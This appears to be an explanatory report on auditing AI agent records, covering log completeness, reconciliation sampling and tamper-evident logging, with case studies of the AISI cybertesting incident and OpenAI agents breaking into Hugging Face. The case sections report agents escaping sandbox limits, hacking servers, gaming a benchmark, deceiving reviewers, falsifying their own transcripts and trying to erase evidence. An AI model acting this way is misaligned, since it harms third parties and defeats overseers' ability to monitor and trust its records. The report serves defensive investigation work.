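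Korman noticed by chance that entries were missing from the audit log, while trying to generate test entries for a feature Pistachio was building. Entries could therefore go missing without anyone intending it, so a missing entry from that period is poor evidence that an employee was hiding something. Korman could not publish a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot appeared to have cut the old chat from its history.

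Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. On 7 July Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and Korman could publish on 18 August. It rated the flaw "important" but declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

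This account comes from Pistachio, which sells security products and was unhappy with the process. Pistachio concedes that Microsoft's refusal to assign a CVE number was consistent with its policy, and credits Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, with finding and disclosing the same flaw a year earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix independently and reported on 22 August that the audit record now listed the files behind a summary, even when the user asked Copilot not to include a link. That result covers only new requests. Korman warned that organisations that had used Copilot before 18 August probably had incomplete logs, and that without a notice from Microsoft many would not have known to look elsewhere.

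Other sources that may help include the compliance records that Copilot interactions leave in users' mailboxes and the interaction history, which can be retrieved through a Microsoft programming interface. In the August retest, the mailbox records listed the files Copilot had consulted. But Microsoft seemed to have changed the format of these records, so the retest doesn't establish that they included the same list in July.

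### Testing what a log covers

The most direct way to test whether a log is complete is to perform known actions and look for each one in it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) did this with Microsoft's product for building agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours in case entries arrived late. The log lacked four types of event that Microsoft documented as logged: sharing, publication, changes to the agent's authentication and changes to its conversation logging. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

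Microsoft repaired the logging after Datadog reported the fault, and in October 2025 all four types appeared. By 13 November two had stopped appearing. In later tests they appeared occasionally or not at all, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. A successful test is therefore good evidence only that logging worked at the time of the test, and detecting an intermittent fault takes many tests. If a system failed to log an event a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten tests in a row all succeeded. For the affected weeks, Datadog suggests searching sign-in records and other activity logs, which can identify who was using Copilot Studio but not which settings they changed.

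Investigators can't use known actions to test a period that is already over, so they use reconciliation instead. They draw a sample of real events from an independent source and look for each one in the guardrail's log. The retailer could take queries from the database's own log and check whether the guardrail has a matching entry for each. The sample has to come from an independent source because one drawn from the guardrail's log would contain only events that the guardrail had recorded.

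Suppose the investigator samples n events and finds them all. If the true missing share is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest missing share that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 100 events are checked and all are found, the missing share is below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 300 events, it is below about 1%. The confidence is 95% because, if 3% or more of the entries were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be less than 5%. If one of the 100 is missing, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%, but it is then more useful to find out why that entry is missing and what else the same cause affected.

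The calculation assumes a random sample from a source that records every event. If a database log omits some kinds of query, sampling from it can't show that the guardrail log omits them too. The source should also be technically separate from the guardrail log. If one program writes both logs, a single crash can remove an event from both, and the sample won't show that it is missing.

Choosing the right source can matter more than taking a large sample. All 31 of the refund agent's lookups appear in the guardrail's log, and 300 more database queries might match as well, but none of these records test whether the log covers the email tool. Even a small sample of the agent's messages from the mail server would show that all of them are missing from the log.

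Even when few entries are missing, they can include those for an incident. If the agent made 40,000 database queries in a quarter, an upper limit of 1% on the missing share still allows nearly 400 without an entry, many more than the 31 lookups in this case. Losses also tend to cluster. With steady traffic, a sample of 300 from a 90-day period has only about a 2% chance of including anything from one ten-minute outage. Sampling can show whether a log is generally reliable, but investigators should match every event from the afternoon of the incident.

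### A network alert at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, staff running an AI evaluation learned of a problem they had missed from a record kept outside the evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on simulated computer networks to measure their hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project.

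AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

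The developers' classifiers for blocking cyberattacks could not have raised an alert, because AISI had turned them off to measure what the models could do. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, so outside connections were not suspicious in themselves. The transcripts contained enough to reconstruct the actions, but AISI had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the "common failure" in this case and similar incidents at other organisations "was that they weren't being monitored."

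The alert was partly luck. It came three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and an agent that had used only ordinary connections might not have set it off. The alert led to only one of the ten affected runs, and the full review found the rest. A random sample of ten runs would have missed all ten about 41% of the time.

Other people and organizations held much of the evidence. GitHub, the platform where the agent proposed its code, held the accounts the agent had created and the messages it had posted. The agent had edited some of its earlier activity to look harmless, so a copy of the final page would be misleading without the edit history. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and investigators in such a case need copies before that happens. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code had also opened it in an isolated environment.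 According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent briefly had access to that environment. The best execution record of that access would be on the person's machine.

Separate runs were also connected. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them. No agent had formally delegated work to another, so an identifier for the parent task would not have shown the link, and investigators had to find it in the content.

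AISI then scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By October it had also introduced real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

### When the absence of an entry is evidence

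The absence of a log entry is evidence that nothing happened only if the event would probably have left an entry. The system must have covered that kind of action and been working at the time. The entry must also have survived until someone copied it, and been in a form that the search would find.

Suppose the retailer asks whether the agent also issued any refunds that afternoon. The guardrail covers the refund tool, and its log contains 32 entries from the same episode, so it was running. If the log has no entry for a refund, and neither the refund tool nor the payment company has a record of one, the agent very probably issued none. The log provides no evidence of whether the agent sent more emails, because the guardrail never covered the email tool.

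The strength of the evidence depends on coverage. Let q be the probability of the event before the search and c the chance that such an event would leave an entry the investigator could find. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)]

If the probability that an event occurred starts at 50%, finding no entry in a log with 99% coverage reduces it to about 1%. With 50% coverage it falls only to 33%, and with no coverage it stays at 50%. The coverage figure c has to fit the event in question. A reconciliation sample gives average coverage for ordinary events, but an action that someone took care to hide may be much less likely to leave an entry.

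Even a complete set of transcripts can leave an incident undetected, because reviewers can overlook the evidence in it. AISI manually reviews transcripts from its published capability evaluations for cheating, and says only that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated without being caught. That caution is reasonable, since Anthropic took until August to find one January case of a model reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

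## Checking whether records were altered

Investigators need to know whether the log entries for an incident are still the ones the guardrail wrote. An operator may have edited the log afterwards, for example to hide the fact that a tool had no guardrail. An intruder may have broken into the logging machine and edited the log to hide what they did. The agent may have changed entries itself if its tools could reach where they were stored. The agent in the AISI incident edited some of its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. An entry may also have been false from the start, because the software wrote it that way by design or through a fault.

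Cryptographic checks can detect edits to a log by an operator, an intruder or an agent if some trace of the original survives where the editor can't reach it. These checks won't detect an entry that was false when it was first written, so investigators need a second record to compare it with.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal alterations. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 agent records and asked readers which records had been altered. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had selected changes that were hard to spot, so cruder edits may be easier to notice.

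### Hash chains

A hash can expose changes to single log entries as well as to a copied file. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table shows the first five entries from the refund agent's episode, with invented four-character hashes. Real hashes typically have 64 characters.

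| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export of all customers: deny | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Lookup of 100 records: allow | 7a1c | e09b |
| 3 | Lookup of 100 records: allow | e09b | 52d4 |
| 4 | Lookup of 100 records: allow | 52d4 | b8f3 |
| 5 | Lookup of 100 records: allow | b8f3 | 1c6e |

To verify the log, an investigator recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one.

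- **An edit.** Somebody changes entry 3 to say that the agent looked up 10 records. The recomputed hash is no longer 52d4, so the check fails at entry 3. If the editor also replaces entry 3's stored hash, the check fails at entry 4, which still has 52d4 as its previous hash.
- **A deletion in the middle.** Somebody removes entry 3, so entry 4 now follows entry 2. It contains 52d4 where the check expects e09b, and the numbering jumps from 2 to 4.
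- **A cut-off end.** Somebody removes entries 4 and 5. The other three entries pass every check, because nothing in them depends on what came later. Only a person who kept the hash 1c6e, or who knows that the log had five entries, can tell that the end is missing.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports the same weakness. The researchers edited or deleted single entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. A hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry.

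The type of verification failure can help explain what happened. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that chains all its decisions and has a verifier that separately reports changed entries, broken links and gaps in the numbering. A gap in the guardrail's own numbering suggests that an entry was lost on the way to the log if the links are intact, or that somebody removed it later if a link is broken.

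Chaining adds very little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured about 22 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for keeping the same events in a plain list. Chaining was 93 times slower, but a single agent step usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

### Rebuilding and anchoring a chain

Hash functions are public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 3, recompute the hashes of entries 3 to 5 and leave a chain that passes every check. Signing the entries with a secret key limits this to people who have the key. That stops many intruders, but the operator often has the key. A valid chain that has never left the operator's control is therefore almost no evidence that the operator didn't alter the log.

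The remedy is an anchor, a copy of the latest hash stored where the log's keeper cannot change it. If the retailer had sent the hash 1c6e to an outside auditor on the afternoon of 3 November, any later rebuild that changed those five entries would have produced a hash that didn't match the auditor's copy. An anchor can't expose edits made before it was sent, so anchoring every few minutes leaves much less time for such edits than anchoring once a month.

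### Forward-secure keys

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a way to protect old entries on a machine that an intruder may later take over. It works as follows:

1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code that covers the chain so far.
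3. It then hashes the key to produce the next one, and erases the old key.

Nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but none of the earlier keys, so they can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive every later key and check the whole log.

A successful check shows that the entries from before the break-in are unchanged. After the break-in, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, the attacker controls what the machine writes, and entries forged then also pass the check. Investigators therefore need separate evidence of when the break-in began. They also have to trust that the logging machine erased its old keys and that nobody misused the starting key, because an operator who has it can forge the entire log.

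The computation is light, but somebody has to run the trusted machine and protect the key. Schneier and Kelsey note that their method is useful only where the logging machine lacks a connection good enough to send every entry elsewhere immediately. Most guardrails are always online, so keeping a live copy on a separate machine is often simpler.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a trusted hash at the end of a chain, an investigator has to process every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root or tree head.

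The log's keeper proves that an entry is in the tree by supplying one neighbouring hash for each level. The investigator combines the entry's own hash with the first neighbour, the result with the second, and so on, then compares the final result with the root. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The retailer could use this to give an outsider the record of the denied export and prove that it is in the log with that root, without disclosing any other customer's data. A separate consistency proof compares roots from two different dates and shows that the later log contains all of the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

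*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype log of this kind. For 80 million events, a proof took about 3 KB, while a hash chain needed up to 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

Checking for alterations doesn't require the log's keeper to be honest, but somebody has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and warn that a keeper who knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

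### Published tree heads and witnesses

A log's keeper can still deceive an auditor who holds a root by showing different people different trees, each internally consistent. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree revealed such a fork until the researchers compared it with externally anchored roots.

Certificate Transparency deals with this problem for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a public log signs its tree heads, and anyone can ask it for inclusion and consistency proofs. Many such systems add witnesses, independent parties that also sign the tree heads. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a new head only after checking that the head is consistent with every one the witness has signed before. One honest witness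 is enough to show that a log has only grown. To show that everyone received the same version, users can require signatures from an agreed number of witnesses.

The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at a given time, the largest consistent tree head the witness had observed for a log had a given root. The witness does not examine the log's entries, so a guardrail operator can have its tree heads witnessed without revealing any decision records. For the same reason, the signatures do not show whether those records are true.

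Users still have to trust that enough witnesses are honest and independent of one another. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 devices with custodians around the world, but one team was behind all of them, and transparency.dev calls for more independent operators. Running witnesses also takes work. A new entry is not protected until the log includes it in a published head.

### Write-once storage and trusted timestamps

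Write-once storage prevents changes rather than revealing them. In compliance mode, AWS's Object Lock stops every user, including the account's root user, from overwriting or deleting a protected version of a file or shortening its retention period. AWS recommends this mode for agents' audit trails. The weaker governance mode lets users with a special permission override the lock.

A locked file is good evidence that nobody has changed it since the upload, if the storage company can be trusted. The lock does not protect against changes made before the upload. It applies to only one version of a file, and a newer version under the same name can hide that one, so investigators should list all versions. Until the lock expires, the operator has to pay for storage and cannot remove mistakes, or personal data that a customer wants deleted.

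A trusted timestamp shows that data existed before a particular time. Under the IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001), an operator sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never receives the log. Investigators must trust the authority's clock and signing key. Timestamping adds little work, particularly if the operator timestamps one tree head for thousands of entries.

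In the refund agent case, a timestamp from 15:00 on 3 November would show that the 32 entries existed in their present form by then. It wouldn't show that the guardrail wrote the first entry at 14:02, because someone could have written all 32 at 14:59.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

None of these methods can detect an event the software never logged, or an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a coding agent's scaffolding write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The scaffolding kept a hash chain over its own record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

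Records can also be wrong by accident. In the same research, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent rejects certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the record looks complete.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example much like the retailer's. An agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, somebody may have dropped the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have used the account. The log can't show which happened. Zhao also proves that signatures and outside checkpoints don't help detect omissions if the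 agent's side writes all the entries, because leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint.

### Recent proposals for agent records

Many of the schemes from 2025 and 2026 apply the methods above to an agent's own log. *Mandato* (2026) chains every decision on an agent's calls and has its tree heads timestamped regularly. According to the paper, an auditor can then verify completeness as well as integrity, but completeness here can only mean that the chain has lost no entries. A call that bypassed the enforcement point would leave no entry in the chain.

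The *Agent Flight Recorder* of Bindschaedler and colleagues groups an agent's actions into Merkle trees and publishes each root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Two companies in a dispute can then check a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. They still need the record and its proof, which the blockchain does not store. For a company's internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough.

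Other proposals change who writes the evidence. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model doesn't have. Investigators can then detect when a model reports a call it never made, but they must trust the software. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the call signs the receipt instead, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. If the retailer's mail provider had done this, there would be a signed receipt for the email that the guardrail never covered.

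The approach needs services to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. Figuera also compared the design with seven other receipt projects and concluded that the receiving service doesn't sign in any of them. The paper's description of one, Signet, doesn't clearly support that conclusion, because Signet lets a tool server sign responses with its own key.

Dai and colleagues keep a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the scaffolding. It logs all traffic between the scaffolding and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. They then check each record against the other to find events that were left out of the scaffolding's record or made up. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record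 that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Figuera | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Takes over the agent's machine, then edits, deletes, reorders or forks the log | Controls the agent and its operator, but not the services' keys | Scaffolding that omits, invents or changes entries |
| Main trust assumption | The blockchain stays available and unchanged | At least one service that the agent calls is honest | The operator is honest, or the model provider has its own copies |
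| Measured cost | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 to anchor 100,000 events | 0.45 ms to create a receipt and 0.28 ms to verify it; 467 bytes | Ledger at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks |
| Remaining gaps | Events that never reach the recorder; entries written after the takeover | Services that issue no receipts; collusion; a log that withholds some receipts | Content of the last tool output, which never returns to the model |

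These figures come from prototypes and are not directly comparable. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic workloads, on which plain logging alone took 20 microseconds per event. Their $2.30 figure is for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum; the same anchoring on Ethereum itself would cost about $6,885. Figuera's times exclude the delay of sending a receipt to a public log. Still, an extra millisecond would hardly slow an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. The greater obstacle is finding an independent party to write or keep the second record.

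### Checks an investigator can run

The investigator can start by verifying the hash chain on an untouched copy, preferably with software the operator didn't supply. They should note the first entry that fails and find out who held the signing keys at the time. A failure doesn't prove tampering, because the same entry can have a different hash if a program saves its fields in another order. Moving a log to a new system can therefore break thousands of links at once. A single broken link in the middle of an incident is harder to explain without tampering.

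Next, investigators can compare the log with copies and hashes outside the operator's control, such as timestamps, witnessed tree heads, an auditor's copy or the model provider's records. Provider records can be very good evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. The retailer learned of the leak on 1 December, so a matching hash from 3 November rules out edits by anyone reacting to the news, while a hash from 2 December could have been taken after such an edit.

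The last check compares the guardrail log with the target systems' execution records. Each of the 31 permitted lookups should have a matching query in the database's log, and each query from the agent's account should have a matching permission. If a permission has no matching query, the permission entry may be false or the lookup may never have run. If a query has no matching permission, the guardrail log may have omitted the entry, the query may have bypassed the guardrail, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends reporting such cases as undecidable and naming the record that would have settled them.

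This comparison can disprove a claim more easily than it can confirm one. If the retailer claims its guardrail checked everything the agent did, one email that certainly came from the agent but has no decision record disproves the claim. To confirm it, the investigator would need independent records of every action the agent could have taken. If one administrator can edit the guardrail, database and mail server logs, a perfect match between them is much weaker evidence than a match with a log that another company keeps.

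## How investigators used agent records in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies began separate investigations without knowing that they were connected. In July 2026, their records turned out to describe the same break-in. Investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents did, although they had almost no guardrail decisions to work from.

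### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

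The agents ran in separate sandboxes and were not supposed to communicate. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and they began leaving one another messages there. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, and many hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's systems.

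Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The available records

OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full abilities. Investigators therefore had no "allow" or "deny" entries from those classifiers for the attack.

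OpenAI later ran its auto-review system on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is useful evidence about the reviewer, but it can't show how the incident would have gone with the reviewer on, because the agent might have stopped or tried something else after a real denial.

Investigators relied on other records.

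| Record | What it helped to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces | What the agents did and what they wrote while deciding | No times for individual actions; gaps and some false entries |
| Copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files | Which agents worked together, and on what | Agents also communicated elsewhere; OpenAI made the copy a week after the attack |
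| Network and cloud alerts | When OpenAI's staff had warning of unusual activity | Little information about purpose |
| Files from an outside storage account | Which credentials the agents had | Only what the agents chose to store there |
| Hugging Face's own records | What happened on Hugging Face's systems | No access to the agents' instructions or reasoning |

The transcripts and the message board were most useful together, because investigators could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. Using both may also explain why two accounts appear to disagree about when the board began. OpenAI's timeline puts the first message at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Greenblatt puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. Greenblatt also reports that the agent that sent the 23:00 message had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could write to that part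 of Artifactory, so the 16:01 entry may be one of that agent's tests. A server log shows that an agent wrote something, but investigators may need the transcript to tell whether the agent meant anyone else to read it.

### How matching credentials connected the two inquiries

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

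OpenAI connected the two incidents through a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. Agents had been using the account to store data and tools. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that OpenAI preserved from the account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

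The matching credentials alone didn't prove that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. OpenAI says the match made a single incident "possible". Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation. Three matches are much harder to explain as coincidence than one, and these were stronger evidence because they came from records that OpenAI didn't control.

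### The outside inquiry

OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset.

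They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did agents take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question.

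The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and, late on the final day, the full copy of the board. OpenAI had chosen the combined set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

On the second visit, the team tested whether the set of 285 transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

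A search for signs of intrusion finds the agents that carried out visible steps of an attack, but it can miss agents that supplied advice, tools or instructions. OpenAI used a broader and simpler search for the third visit. It supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address, which brought the total, including the earlier set, to about 1,300. The team learned only on this visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

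### How much activity the transcripts covered

The team repeated the test on the larger set with 100 new messages, a form of reconciliation sampling. An AI model searched the transcripts and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. It identified a likely author for six more without finding the action, and found no author for one. (A more detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so one of its counts is probably off by one.)

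The result suggests that agents in the dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it, because parts of many transcripts were missing. An investigator could therefore have the right agent's transcript and find that it contains no record of the action in question.

Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. With one author missing, the best estimate for the share of messages by agents in the dataset is 99%, but sampling error alone means the true share could be as low as just above 95%. For captured actions, the best estimate is 93% and the equivalent lower limit is about 87%.

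The test also covers only activity on the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the team drew its sample from the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. Agents also exchanged messages in other parts of Artifactory and shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory, which the team found plausible but did not check carefully. The team's searches of the transcripts suggested that communication outside Artifactory was a small share of the total.

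### Lost activity and missing times

Some of the activity was missing because an agent's container, the isolated environment where its commands ran, had been reset. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages remained on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning trace about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. Without the board, investigators could easily have missed the gap in the transcript.

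The team estimated from the resets that agents lost about 3% to 4% of their activity after they found the board. Other transcripts ended early. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. The team suspects that something outside the agents shut them down but did not establish what.

Some agents hoped to cause a reset to erase evidence of cheating. The team saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. A successful attempt would have erased part of the record the team was searching, but the agents' many failures on the board made the team fairly confident that none had succeeded.

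The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI told the team it could not reconstruct in the time available. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had received the real time, for example by checking the system clock, and evenly spaced the steps between those moments.

To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. These tests came disproportionately from stretches with many known times. Estimates could be much worse where known times were sparse, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the team's estimates for these were within a few minutes.

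The recorded times are accurate enough to show that the attack grew sharply around midday on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents made a discovery first if they acted minutes apart. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the one whose method spread across the board, but the team says inaccurate times could explain this apparent order.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 and 19 July. That access probably allowed them to delete or edit messages. The team found only failed attempts to do so in the transcripts, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. It concluded that significant alteration was unlikely. A tamper-evident copy would have given stronger grounds for that conclusion.

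### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified tool calls, in which the command or result shown differed from what had happened. Every case the team found was a small test and easy to recognise. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript showed a different one.

The true number is probably higher. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts, and the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. An earlier search for deception had missed this kind of falsification entirely. The activity was complex and often ran in the background, and some of it may have been in the missing parts of transcripts.

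More searching can't expose every falsified entry. A clumsy falsification leaves a mismatch between the command and its result, but a careful one would look like an ordinary tool call. A hash chain wouldn't help either, because the entry would be false when it was first written. The best check would be an execution record from a system the agent couldn't alter, such as a log at Hugging Face.

The team had reasons to think it hadn't missed extensive falsification. The agents' preparations were visible in their transcripts, and their reasoning traces often described the plan openly. A search found no evidence that agents were manipulating the reasoning traces themselves. The team also found no cases between small tests and hiding whole operations, which it would have expected if some agents had advanced from one to the other. These are good reasons, but they don't establish that any particular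 tool call is genuine. Investigators still need to confirm a tool result elsewhere when an important finding depends on it.

OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding, since it states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside team found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors used logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other runs. The two reports came out on the same day, and the outside team had not read OpenAI's beforehand, so neither report resolves the difference.

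### Using AI to analyse the logs

Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched for types of behaviour, traced messages and wrote up what they found. The team ran 12 searches across the full set for subjects such as transcript tampering and attempts to deceive or alert people. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team didn't have time to read much of the output from some searches.

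The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no group of people could have covered the same material in six days.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a person reading the original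 passage.

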